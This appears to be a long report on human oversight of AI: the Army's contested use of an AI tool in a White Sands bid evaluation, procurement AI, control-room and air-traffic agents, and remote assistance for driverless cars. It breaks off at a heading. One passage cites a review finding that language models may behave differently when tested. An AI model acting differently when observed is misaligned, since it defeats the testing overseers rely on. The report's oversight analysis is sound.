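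### The White Sands contract

The Army received three bids for the White Sands work. GAO's decision gives the ratings for two of them.

| | Trax | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
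| Mission capability overall | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The source selection authority concluded that Southwest Range's bid was technically superior and worth the additional $29.4 million, and awarded it the contract.

The dispute over AI concerns the one weakness in the table. The evaluation board criticised Trax for proposing to take over the existing staff by mirroring the range's organisational structure. Trax replied that its bid used the word "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that the section on existing staff described no such plan. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness in error but argued that the mistake was harmless.

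GAO agreed with the Army and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. A losing bidder has to show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The source selection authority had listed the weakness when he compared the bids, but he explained his preference for Southwest Range by that company's strengths and did not discuss the weakness. Continuity of operations also counted for significantly less than management and staffing. GAO's decision does not mention AI, so it neither supports nor rejects the claim that a machine wrote the weakness.

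GAO's reasoning about the award itself is fairly strong, because Southwest Range still had nine strengths of either kind to Trax's five after the weakness was removed. Its reasoning is less reassuring about the review. An unsupported criticism passed through the evaluation board and into the document that justified a contract of almost $450 million, and the Army conceded the error only after the criticized company complained. The table lists 15 strengths and weaknesses for the two bids, so at ten minutes each, one person could have checked them all against the bids in two and a half hours.

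Trax then filed a complaint with the US Court of Federal Claims in late July, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*. Trax alleged that the Army used AI that hallucinated several times and made Trax's bid look weaker than it was. In the complaint, Trax called the weakness "a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026). Trax also argued that, given the difference in price, removing the weakness could have changed the award.

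These were allegations, and Trax had little evidence for them at that point. The Army had told Trax that the source selection authority did not use AI but, according to Trax, refused to say whether the evaluation board had. This mattered because, in Trax's account, the authority had simply adopted the board's findings. If the board had used AI, the authority could have based its decision on AI output even if it had not used AI itself.

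(Federal News Network also has GAO saying that "this harmless error did not prejudice" Trax. The words come from the Army's own brief, which GAO quoted before agreeing with it.)

### What the Army did with AI

National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* describes a ruling that the court publicly reissued on 22 September 2026. During the tender, the Army had asked an analyst to test an AI platform called FAST TRACK to see if it could help with future source selections. The analyst used it to evaluate all three White Sands bids.

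The government at first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of the three AI reports and had found it unusable. It argued that the reports had played no part in the decision and did not belong in the official record of the tender. But according to later declarations, the reports on Trax and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

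The court ordered the government to include the reports, which were relevant because they assessed the actual bids. Officials working on the award had looked at them, and the whole board had met to look at the report on one bidder. The government said the analyst had produced the reports only after the board finished its evaluation. The court thought this unlikely because several passages in the board's evaluation of the third bidder were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, to the AI report on that bidder.

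The court distinguished between considering a report and relying on it. Whether the board had found the AI output usable had "no bearing on whether it was considered". This is consistent with the experiments on review, which suggest that an evaluator who has read a wrong assessment cannot simply set it aside. Under the ruling, an agency can't keep an AI report out of the record by calling it a test.

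Trax lost on the main allegation. The text about Trax and Southwest Range overlapped very little with the AI reports, and the court found that Trax had identified no error it could trace to AI. The court refused to give the board's findings less deference just because AI might have influenced them. National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* reports that the court held "more is needed" to show improper reliance and rejected the challenge to the contract.

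The weakness was therefore wrong, but nobody has established that an AI tool invented it. A human evaluator skimming the bid could have noticed the word "mirroring" and attached it to the wrong section. Searching for the word would not have exposed the error, because by Trax's own account the bid contained it. To catch the error, someone would have had to read the section on existing staff.

The strongest evidence of AI influence concerns the bidder that was not part of the dispute. The near-identical sentences suggest that somebody copied text, but the text may still have been accurate. The finished evaluation would look the same whether the evaluator checked each sentence against the bid before keeping it or pasted the text in without reading the bid.

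On 5 October the court issued a separate order for more information about the government's declarations. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026), in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions*, reported that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not be sanctioned for misstating facts about the Army's use of AI to evaluate bids. This is very probably the Trax case. The order is not itself a sanction, and the attorneys may have repeated in good faith what the Army told them. If so, even the Army's own lawyers could not find out who had used the tool, which suggests that others who need to know would also struggle to find out.

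### A record of who produced each finding

According to Trax, the Army did not explain how the mistaken weakness arose. The cause matters beyond the lawsuit because it determines where else to look for errors. If an AI tool wrote the weakness, the Army should check everything else the tool wrote about all three bids. If one evaluator misread a page, it should check that evaluator's other findings. If someone mixed up two findings while assembling the report, the other findings may be unaffected. Without a record of what happened, the Army has to check everything or risk missing other errors.

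A useful record needs only a few entries for each finding:

- the page of the bid that supports it
- the person or the AI tool, including the version, that wrote the first draft
- the person who compared it with the bid, and when
- any change that person made, and why.

In the Trax case, the government and the court disagreed about whether the analyst had produced the AI reports before or after the board finished its work. If the board had saved dated drafts, they would have helped to settle this point by showing which text came first.

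The record should also keep any rating an evaluator gave before seeing the AI's evaluation. Otherwise, the source selection authority might mistake three ratings of "good" for independent opinions when all three board members had first read an AI report that rated the bid "good".

A log can't prove that an evaluator thought about a finding, because she can enter a page number and her initials without opening the bid. But it can reveal some failures, such as 360 approvals in one afternoon, and it lets an auditor check whether the cited pages support a sample of 20 approved findings. At one minute per finding, keeping the log for the city's tender would take six hours, the same as the random check. It would take much less if the software filled in the draft's origin and time automatically.

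Buyers also have legal reasons to keep such a record. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January 2026 ruling in which the same court blocked a different Army order because the Army had not explained its technical evaluation fully enough for a judge to review it. National Law Review concludes that a bidder may be able to challenge unexplained ratings even without proof that AI caused a specific error. A buyer that lets AI draft its findings and keeps only the final scores risks such a challenge on every tender.

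The Trax ruling does not oblige agencies to preserve every AI-generated analysis, according to National Law Review, and this weakens the incentive it gives them. The court could compare the board's text with the AI reports only because the reports still existed. If an agency deletes such reports as drafts, a losing bidder may never be able to trace an error to them, and Trax lost because it could not trace one. Requiring agencies to keep all AI assessments of actual bids until the protest period ends would close this gap at little cost.

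### What US rules require

As of late October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how US agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main body of rules on US government purchasing. The EU's AI Act does not list bid evaluation as a high-risk use either, so European buyers get no more specific instruction from it.

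Under the FAR's general rules, which still apply when AI is used, the source selection authority must exercise "independent judgment" and document the decision. According to an interpretation in National Law Review, AI may help sort or summarise long bids, but evaluators cannot simply adopt its output. The rule does not define how much checking makes a judgment independent. An official who thinks carefully about a 40-page summary has exercised judgment, but may still misjudge the bid if the summary describes a plan that the bid doesn't contain.

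Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network in August, said that agencies now "have to prove a human meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI produced. The September ruling instead required the bidder to show that AI had caused an error, and it did not presume that a finding was unreliable just because an AI report had covered the same ground. Rushing may still prove right about cases in which the agency's own explanation lacks detail.

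Before the Trax case, another contractor, Salient CRGT, made a similar claim, alleging that part of the Defense Department had used AI instead of its own staff to evaluate bids. GAO treated the claim as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026, according to Washington Technology, so the case does not show whether the allegation was true.

Bidders have trouble making such claims because they rarely know when an agency has used AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, requires minimum safeguards for AI uses classed as "high-impact". David Timm, a procurement lawyer, found that few civilian agencies report bid evaluation as high-impact. He thinks they have either not put the safeguards in place or not disclosed them. The Defense Department has mentioned AI assistance in several recent tenders, so bidders there at least know what to ask about.

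Alan Chvotkin, another lawyer interviewed by Federal News Network, wants agencies to state in the invitation to bid whether they will use AI, where, and how a person will validate the results. He distinguishes using AI to check whether a bid is complete from using it to judge the bid. Buyers would benefit from adopting this distinction even without a rule. A contracting officer can quickly find a form that a tool wrongly reports missing, but a wrongly assigned weakness can be mistaken for an expert opinion. Disclosure does not ensure that anyone checks the findings, but it lets a losing bidder request the AI report while it still exists.

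The losing bidder is one of the better reviewers available because it knows its own bid thoroughly and has every reason to look for errors. However, it will complain about an invented weakness but not an invented strength, and it sees the findings only after the award, when the buyer has a decision to defend. A buyer could make better use of bidders' knowledge by showing each one the factual statements about its own bid before anyone assigns scores, and allowing two days for corrections. The buyer would have to prevent bidders from adding anything new.

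### Awarding contracts and flagging suspect tenders

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet with responsibility for public procurement. He said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and that this would rid them of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal. When Rama announced its new role, the government did not explain how people would check its decisions. The decree that appointed his cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, so legal responsibility stayed with a person.

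An announcement of this kind is not evidence that a machine has chosen a contractor. The promise about corruption is also too broad because, although nobody can bribe software, people still write the criteria, decide which documents it receives and maintain it. An official who wants a particular company to win can require experience that only that company has, and the system may then apply the requirement consistently. A person who reviewed only Diella's scores would find nothing wrong with them, so the check has to cover the criteria before any bids arrive.

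Outside experts pose the opposite problem, because they may use AI in an evaluation without telling anyone. On 30 October 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, issued a decision on outside experts' use of AI in evaluating EU-funded projects. Public funders often pay such experts to assess applications for research and innovation grants. The experts usually work on their own computers, which leaves the funder no logs to inspect. The funder also cannot reliably tell from a well-written assessment whether the expert read the application. It can require experts to declare any use of AI and to cite the pages behind each criticism. The page references are probably more useful, because the funder can check them even if the declaration is false.

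Brazil's federal audit court uses an AI tool called ALICE to read newly published tender documents and alert auditors to possible irregularities. The auditors then investigate and decide whether to act. The tool does not score bids or choose a supplier, so a false alarm takes up some of an auditor's time without losing a company a contract.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 tenders contain a serious irregularity, and a tool flags 60 tenders, including 12 of the 20. Auditors who open 60 tenders at random would find about one irregular case, while auditors who open the 60 flagged tenders could find up to 12. The tool helps even though four in five alerts are false, because the auditors don't have time to read all 1,000 tenders. Eight irregular tenders remain among the other 940, so the auditors should open a few of those as well.

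Flagging also makes it easier to keep the human decision separate from the AI output. An alert is not evidence, so an auditor has to find evidence in the tender documents before she can accuse anyone. An evaluator who receives a finished paragraph and rating for a bid, however, can sign them unchanged. A buyer could instead have AI point to the passages that seem relevant to each criterion and leave the evaluators to write the findings. This would save less time than a complete draft, though probably still a good deal in a tender with 12 long bids. The evaluators could still miss a passage that the tool failed to point out, but they would have read the ones they wrote about.

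Nobody seems to have published data on how often people who review AI evaluations of real bids catch the AI's errors, in government or private purchasing. A buyer can measure this itself by planting false findings in an AI evaluation of an old tender whose result is no longer in dispute, then having evaluators who did not work on the original tender review it.

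## Control rooms and air traffic control

Control-room operators oversee systems that keep running while they think, such as a power grid, a chemical plant, a nuclear reactor or the aircraft in a block of airspace. They watch measurements on several screens, respond to alarms, follow written procedures, and give instructions to machines or to people such as pilots and field engineers. Much of a shift is routine, but a fault may need a response within minutes or seconds, whereas a bid evaluator who doubts an AI finding can leave it until the next morning.

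*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) warned that grid companies had coped with growing complexity by gradually adding applications and screens, and that this was becoming too much for operators to manage. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation on AI assistants for infrastructure, still describes control rooms as fragmented workplaces that add to operators' mental load. A single AI recommendation could spare an operator a search through a dozen screens, but she would then have to judge the recommendation, which is harder than reading an alarm.

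### Alarms, control rules and learned advice

Consider a methanol tank that nitrogen keeps under pressure. If the pressure drops, air can enter and form a flammable mixture. An alarm sounds when the pressure *p* falls below a set limit, and leaves the response to the operator. A fixed control rule responds by itself, for example by setting the nitrogen valve to

*u* = *u*₀ + *K*(*p*target − *p*)

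where *u*₀ is the normal valve position and *K* determines how strongly the valve reacts to a drop in pressure. An engineer can list most of the ways either device can fail, such as a broken sensor, a badly chosen limit or a valve that sticks, and can test for each one before the plant starts.

A learned model also turns measurements into a valve setting, but its parameters come from training, and nobody can tell from them when its answer will be wrong. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. The reward is highest when the process measurements are closest to their targets. It does not favour sparing a pump or saving nitrogen unless that affects the same measurements.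 An operator who knows this has some idea of when to doubt the model.

Errors in such advice are also harder to see. The operator can check an alarm against the pressure gauge, but if the model recommends opening the valve to 42% when it should be 35%, no instrument shows the correct setting. As a safeguard, Abbas and colleagues add a second model, built from expert knowledge and physical equations, that calculates a range for the setting. If the learned model's value falls outside this range, the operator sees only the range and the written procedure. This should stop gross errors, but a wrong value inside the range still gets through.

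### The air traffic control case

Gaube and colleagues tried their oversight template on four cases, including air traffic control. Each controller is responsible for one sector of airspace and for handing aircraft over safely to the next sector, while supervisors watch several sectors at once.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI task | Predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, detect possible collisions and recommend ways to avoid them |
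| Known failures | Wrong input data, wrong predictions, a solution that creates a new conflict, or no access to something the controller knows |
| Controller | Monitors predictions and recommendations for one sector continuously |
| Supervisor | Watches the tools and the workload across sectors, and merges or splits sectors |
| Monitoring signals | Conflict alerts, unexpected weather or error reports, and mismatches with flight strips or with reports from ground staff |
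| Interventions | Accept, change or override the advice; ask a pilot, supervisor or ground staff; switch off a function and work by hand; call technical support |

Controllers record their instructions for each aircraft on a slip called a flight strip, which also lets colleagues see what the controller is planning. Gaube and colleagues warn that automating a task can disrupt this kind of coordination. For instance, if an AI system changed a route without updating the strip, the colleague who prepares the handover would work from old information.

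A rough calculation shows how many seconds a controller might have, which the case does not specify. Two aircraft flying towards each other at the same height, each at 450 knots, close at 15 nautical miles a minute, and they must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. If they are 20 nautical miles apart when the controller realises that the system has missed the conflict, she must choose and give an instruction, and the pilot must carry it out, within 60 seconds. She can ask a supervisor about a conflict predicted 20 minutes ahead, but she hardly has time to do so here.

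A slow warning leaves the controller less time to act. *AIRHILT* (Garib and Kambhampaty, 2025) presents a simulated assistant that listens to radio calls, analyses camera images and tracks aircraft positions. In preliminary tests with runway conflicts, its first warning took about 7.7 seconds on average, and transcribing speech alone took about 5.9 seconds. An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers some 550 metres in 7.7 seconds.

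The case also describes AI that does more than controllers' current tools. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that these tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them. The closest system to automated decision-making they found is ARGOS, which uses hand-written methods. It is a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and is not yet in operation. The entries on accepting or overriding recommendations are therefore a plan for oversight that nobody has tried on live traffic.

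### AI agents in a controllers' exam

NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, trains new controllers at its own college. Their first course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector, with someone playing the pilots. Carvell and colleagues, who include NATS staff, turned this course into an exam for AI agents. They kept four of its six areas of competence and left out radio communication and human factors.

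Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that it had not encountered before. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a certified assessor then graded each area. The first agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. The second, Falcon, uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths. The developers revised Hawk after the first round and entered it again.

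| Agent and date of exam | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, planning, controlling |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning, controlling | Safety |

Candidates must be satisfactory in every area, so both agents failed. The assessor's comments record no loss of minimum separation (5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically) for either agent. Both still failed on safety because the college teaches controllers to *ensure* separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows.

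Suppose the pilot of an aircraft at 26,000 feet wants to climb to 32,000, while another aircraft is crossing its path at 30,000. The two will come within 5 miles of each other in three minutes. At a predicted 2,000 feet a minute, the first aircraft will be more than 1,000 feet above the other by then, so an agent that relies on the prediction may clear it to climb all the way. But if it climbs at only 1,500 feet a minute, it will be just 500 feet above. A controller who ensures separation stops the climb at 29,000 feet until the aircraft have passed. The delay uses some extra fuel, but preventing a collision doesn't depend on someone noticing a slow climb in time.

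This rule helps an overseer more than another warning would, because it removes the deadline. If the AI system crashes or the controller is distracted after a safe instruction, the aircraft stay apart. For Hawk, the assessor recorded one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. A score that counted only actual losses of separation would have missed all seven.

Despite the study's title, the people "in the loop" graded the agents and did not supervise them, so the study does not test human oversight and cannot show whether a controller would have caught the seven mistakes. The grades are reasonably dependable. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees, and their rankings agreed moderately well (a mean correlation of 0.59). The instructors were at least as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

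### The European aviation levels and rule proposal

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI applications into three levels:

- Level 1 assists a person or augments what the person can do.
- Level 2 covers cooperation and collaboration between a person and an AI system.
- Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be present only remotely or not at all.

A tool that flags a conflict and leaves the solution to the controller would presumably be Level 1, and an agent that shares control of a sector with her would presumably be Level 2. The levels describe how people and machines divide the work, and even a Level 1 tool can be hard to oversee because of automation bias.

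Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply directly to aviation, so the sector needs its own rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The consultation was open for three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2 and covers assurance, human factors and ethics. The framework is generic, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to the rules of each branch of aviation. The second proposal matters more to control centres because controllers and pilots need different information and intervene in different ways.

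### Grids and railways

The European research project AI4REALNET is developing AI assistants for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. It began in October 2023 and runs until March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. It covers three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI.

When a power line is close to overloading, the operator may be able to relieve it by changing how lines connect at a substation, so that the power takes another path. Finding the right change is slow. Twenty switches with two positions each have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and simulating them all at one second each would take 12 days. A learned agent can propose one combination almost immediately.

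The operator can then run the ordinary simulation on that single proposal in a second. This gives her a check that a bid evaluator lacks, because physics determines whether the line will be overloaded, whatever the agent recommends. The check covers only what the simulation includes, so a wrong demand forecast could cause errors in both the agent's proposal and the simulation. Bessa's list of components also includes a learned model that predicts power flows. It is trained to satisfy physical constraints, but an operator who used it to check the agent would be relying on a second learned system.

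The project's interface shows operators the state of the network, warns them of risks and offers suggestions they can adopt. Another component tries to predict when an AI agent will fail. These predictions could help operators direct their attention, provided someone measures how many failures the component misses.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, describes demonstrations in simulated grids, railways and airspace. The researchers have defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, and they simulate cyberattacks and failures to test how the agents recover. They have also written protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but the report gives no results from operators. Bessa planned to combine the components in April 2026 on a virtual machine at RTE, the French grid operator. This test installation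 would not put the agents in control of the grid.

### Operators with AI advice in a simulated plant

The formaldehyde plant study is one of the few that compared people with and without AI advice. Abbas and colleagues tested 47 participants in two groups, although the reported group sizes add up to 48. Both groups had written procedures on the screen. The AI group also had a box showing the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before any alarm, and a suggested response.

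Every participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to slow a pump while a backup supply started up. The third began with a fault in the cooling system that nobody could fix from the control room. While a field engineer dealt with it, the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating as more alarms came in.

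The AI group reacted sooner, recovered faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and reported less workload. Both groups were about equally good at regaining control of the plant and avoiding serious consequences. But the AI group had lower situational awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what the plant was doing, and scored lower on overall performance. When alarms piled up in the third scenario, participants with AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the advice precisely.

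The lower overall score is hard to interpret because Abbas and colleagues define it at one point by recovery time, which would favour the AI group, and at another by how correctly participants stabilised the plant. They also claim in their abstract that the system increases situational awareness, but the comparison between the groups contradicts this. They rightly call the analysis exploratory.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about oversight, because the researchers treated the AI's suggested settings as ideal and measured error as how far participants departed from them. A participant who rejected a bad suggestion would have scored worse, so the experiment measured how well people follow good advice and can't show how often they catch bad advice. It does show that checking adds work even when the advice is good, since participants who thought it important to validate the suggestions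 opened more displays of the process.

Such participants may also not be typical of control-room operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), from the same research programme, describes an experiment with 92 people in four groups, one of which had AI support. The participants' average age was 25, and only some knew control-room work. Experienced operators might understand the plant better, or they might find a new suggestion box more distracting.

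In a nuclear experiment that Abbas and colleagues summarise, 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators passed a qualification test, then used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. With the system, they made 25% fewer errors, decided 25% faster and reported less mental workload. The summary gives no time limit and does not mention any wrong advice. It also omits the baseline number of errors, and a fall from 40 to 30 would matter much more than a fall from four to three. Another group designed a rule-based system for nuclear emergencies that cut the number of operators' tasks by 95% in scenario tests. Its designers acknowledged that it still needed rigorous verification and covered only the early stage of an emergency.

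Outside such experiments, AI is already common in infrastructure, but mostly for other tasks. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, lists fault detection and predictive maintenance among its widespread uses. A maintenance engineer who receives a doubtful prediction can usually inspect the machine before acting.

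| Field | Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | Tools predict paths and flag conflicts; the controller decides | Deployed |
| Air traffic | ARGOS, which automates decisions with hand-written methods | Prototype |
| Air traffic | Hawk and Falcon control a training sector | Simulation |
| Aviation | An assistant warns pilots and controllers of conflicts | Simulation |
| Infrastructure in general | AI detects faults and predicts maintenance needs | Deployed |
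| Grids and railways | AI4REALNET agents suggest actions to operators | Simulation; test installation at RTE planned for April 2026 |
| Chemical plants | A learned model suggests procedures and valve settings | Simulation with participants |
| Nuclear plants | A support system identifies the right procedure | Experiment with students |

### What these sectors add to a named overseer

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence", but it sets no exam for it. Trainee air traffic controllers at NATS, by contrast, take written and oral tests as well as simulator exercises, and a single clear safety error can badly damage a grade. Their five-month course is only the first stage towards a licence, and its objectives trace back to British regulations. An employer therefore does not decide alone whether a controller is competent, whereas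 a company usually makes that decision itself when it assigns someone to review AI-drafted disclosures.

Procedures set out how operators should respond to a known fault and when to pass it on. In the third plant scenario, the supervisor tells the operator that the problem needs a field engineer, so she does not waste time on a fault she can't fix. The overseer can also compare AI advice with the procedures, and if a recommendation departs from the written steps, she has a concrete reason to question it.

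Fallback modes let people keep working without the AI system. According to Gaube and colleagues, many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft as soon as possible. Unlike a driverless car, which can pull over, an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so switching off the AI system is safe only if something else takes over.

Relying on manual control as a fallback also limits how far AI may raise the workload. Suppose controllers can handle 15 aircraft in a sector by hand and 20 with AI. If the AI fails when the sector is full, they have five more aircraft than they can handle. Even if supervisors stop all new arrivals at once and one aircraft leaves every two minutes, the controllers are overloaded for ten minutes. The organisation has to keep traffic at 15 or show that its controllers can manage the overload for that long. Controllers also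 need regular practice without AI, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

Independent protection systems act when both the operator and the AI have failed. A nuclear reactor has equipment that shuts it down automatically when certain measurements cross a limit. The simulated formaldehyde plant has safety valves and a rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release excess pressure. These devices respond to high pressure whatever its cause, so they work equally well whether a person or a learned model chose the bad valve setting.

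Their value depends on real independence. Suppose that the operator and the AI together mishandle one fault in 1,000, and that the protection system fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen in one fault in a million. But if 5% of the mishandled faults come from a broken sensor that also disables the protection system, the combined rate is

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00005

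or about one in 20,000, some 50 times worse. An engineer who adds AI advice therefore has to find out which sensors, networks and power supplies it shares with the protection system.

Incident reporting covers harmless mistakes as well as accidents. In the air traffic case, systems log every controller action and conversation with pilots, and engineers can replay an incident. The record also includes AI errors that caused no safety incident. New software often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it. ESG and procurement teams seldom have anything comparable, and they tend to handle a near miss by just correcting the spreadsheet.

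### Whether the experience transfers to learned systems

The sector already has licences, simulators and backups, but some of its safeguards suit learned AI better than others. Independent protection, fallback modes and the rule of ensuring separation work regardless of what caused an error, so they should carry over well. They were never meant to depend on a complete list of faults, because people also make mistakes that nobody has listed.

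Test results are a weaker guide to how a learned model will perform than to how a human trainee will. An examiner who watches a trainee handle three difficult exercises can infer a good deal about the fourth, because a person who understands why two aircraft must stay apart will usually apply the same idea to new traffic. A learned model may handle a thousand crossings correctly and still fail on one that looks ordinary to a controller.

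Without that inference, only the amount of testing counts. Falcon controlled traffic for an hour and a half without a loss of separation. If such losses happen at random at a constant rate, the highest rate that fits this result at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of hours, or two an hour. To show that losses happen less than once in 10,000 hours, an agent would need 30,000 hours without one. Computers can simulate that many hours, but the result depends on the simulated traffic, which may not include the case that the model gets wrong.

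Learned systems are also harder to repair after an incident. Hawk's assessor complained that the agent planned only for the short term, so its developers changed its logic to detect conflicts earlier. In the next round, its planning grade rose to satisfactory. To fix the same problem in a learned agent, developers would have to change the training data or the reward and train it again, and the new version might fail in cases that the old one handled well. The old version's incident record would then be weaker evidence of how the new one will perform. Carvell and colleagues intend to develop reward functions from instructors' feedback, which would at least bring training closer to what controllers mean by safety.

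Coldicutt and colleagues are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI, such as large language models. They conclude that its growing use in critical infrastructure is likely to create risks that current assurance methods cannot handle. Their reasons include that these models can invent information, produce results that are hard to reproduce, and behave differently when tested. These concerns apply to Garib and Kambhampaty's assistant, which uses a language model to reason about conflicts. They apply less to a narrow model that predicts only an aircraft's path, because engineers can compare each prediction with where the aircraft went.

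The review covers 333 sources, but its search was limited to 20 days and included news reports and social media posts along with academic work. It is more useful for identifying gaps than for determining how large the risks are. One gap is that measurable safety gains often come with new harms that are scattered or slow to appear, and comparing accident rates before and after installation can miss them. In the formaldehyde experiment, faster recovery was easy to measure, but the operators' poorer understanding of the plant might matter only when the AI was unavailable.

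Coldicutt and colleagues also criticise the opacity of AI supply chains. A control room may buy a learned model that the vendor built on another company's model, with neither company describing the training data. An operator licensed for the plant still cannot know which situations were missing from that data. The buyer can ask in the contract for this information and for notice before any update, so that operators can practise with the new version in the simulator before they depend on it.

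## Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi usually has nobody following it the way an air traffic controller follows an aircraft. It drives by itself until it meets something it cannot resolve, and then it sends a question to a person in an office, who may be on another continent. This is called remote assistance, and it differs from two other ways of involving a person:

- A safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the road and takes over if the automated system makes a mistake. Companies use safety drivers mainly for testing.
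- A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a data connection.
- A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle goes on driving itself.

Remote driving is sensitive to delay. If the connection takes a quarter of a second in each direction, a car at 65 mph travels about 15 metres after a hazard appears before the remote driver's braking can take effect, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 10 mph, it travels just over two metres.

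In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can only advise a truck, much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. Tesla's assistants can also drive a stranded car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

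### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time the software recognised that a collision was imminent, it could no longer prevent one. The system was designed to rely on the safety driver to act in such an emergency.

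The safety driver was looking towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They named her distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber, whose managers could review recordings of safety drivers but rarely did. The company had stopped putting a second person in the car. It also lacked adequate measures against complacency, even though decades of vigilance research gave Uber reason to expect it in people watching a system that usually works.

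Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control over the outcome for which she was blamed, because she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it. But Uber had designed a job in which attention tends to lapse, and it seldom checked for lapses.

### One request, step by step

Remote assistance avoids this problem because the vehicle contacts the person when it needs help, for example when it approaches roadworks where the cones are in an unusual pattern. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's letter describe the process.

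1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It remains in control and keeps looking for an answer itself.
2. Software assigns the question to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The assistant sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car perceives. She can rewind the video to see what happened just before.
4. She answers the question. In harder cases she can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider.
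5. The car compares her advice with what its sensors show at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.
6. The car drives on, and the assistant returns to the pool to wait for a question from any other car.

Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers.

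If the remote assistant doesn't answer, the vehicle is supposed to make itself safe. Aurora's trucks would pull off the motorway. A robotaxi from Motional, another of the seven companies, stays stopped, and the company may send someone to it. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose the connection. But a car that is still connected may keep waiting for a busy assistant, and in San Francisco some cars waited in the middle of traffic.

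Remote assistance, like routing by confidence, fails if the system doesn't detect that it needs help. Uber's software in Tempe didn't detect the danger until it was too late to request help. A remote assistant would have been no use, but an attentive safety driver could have braked without waiting for a request.

### A wrong answer in Austin

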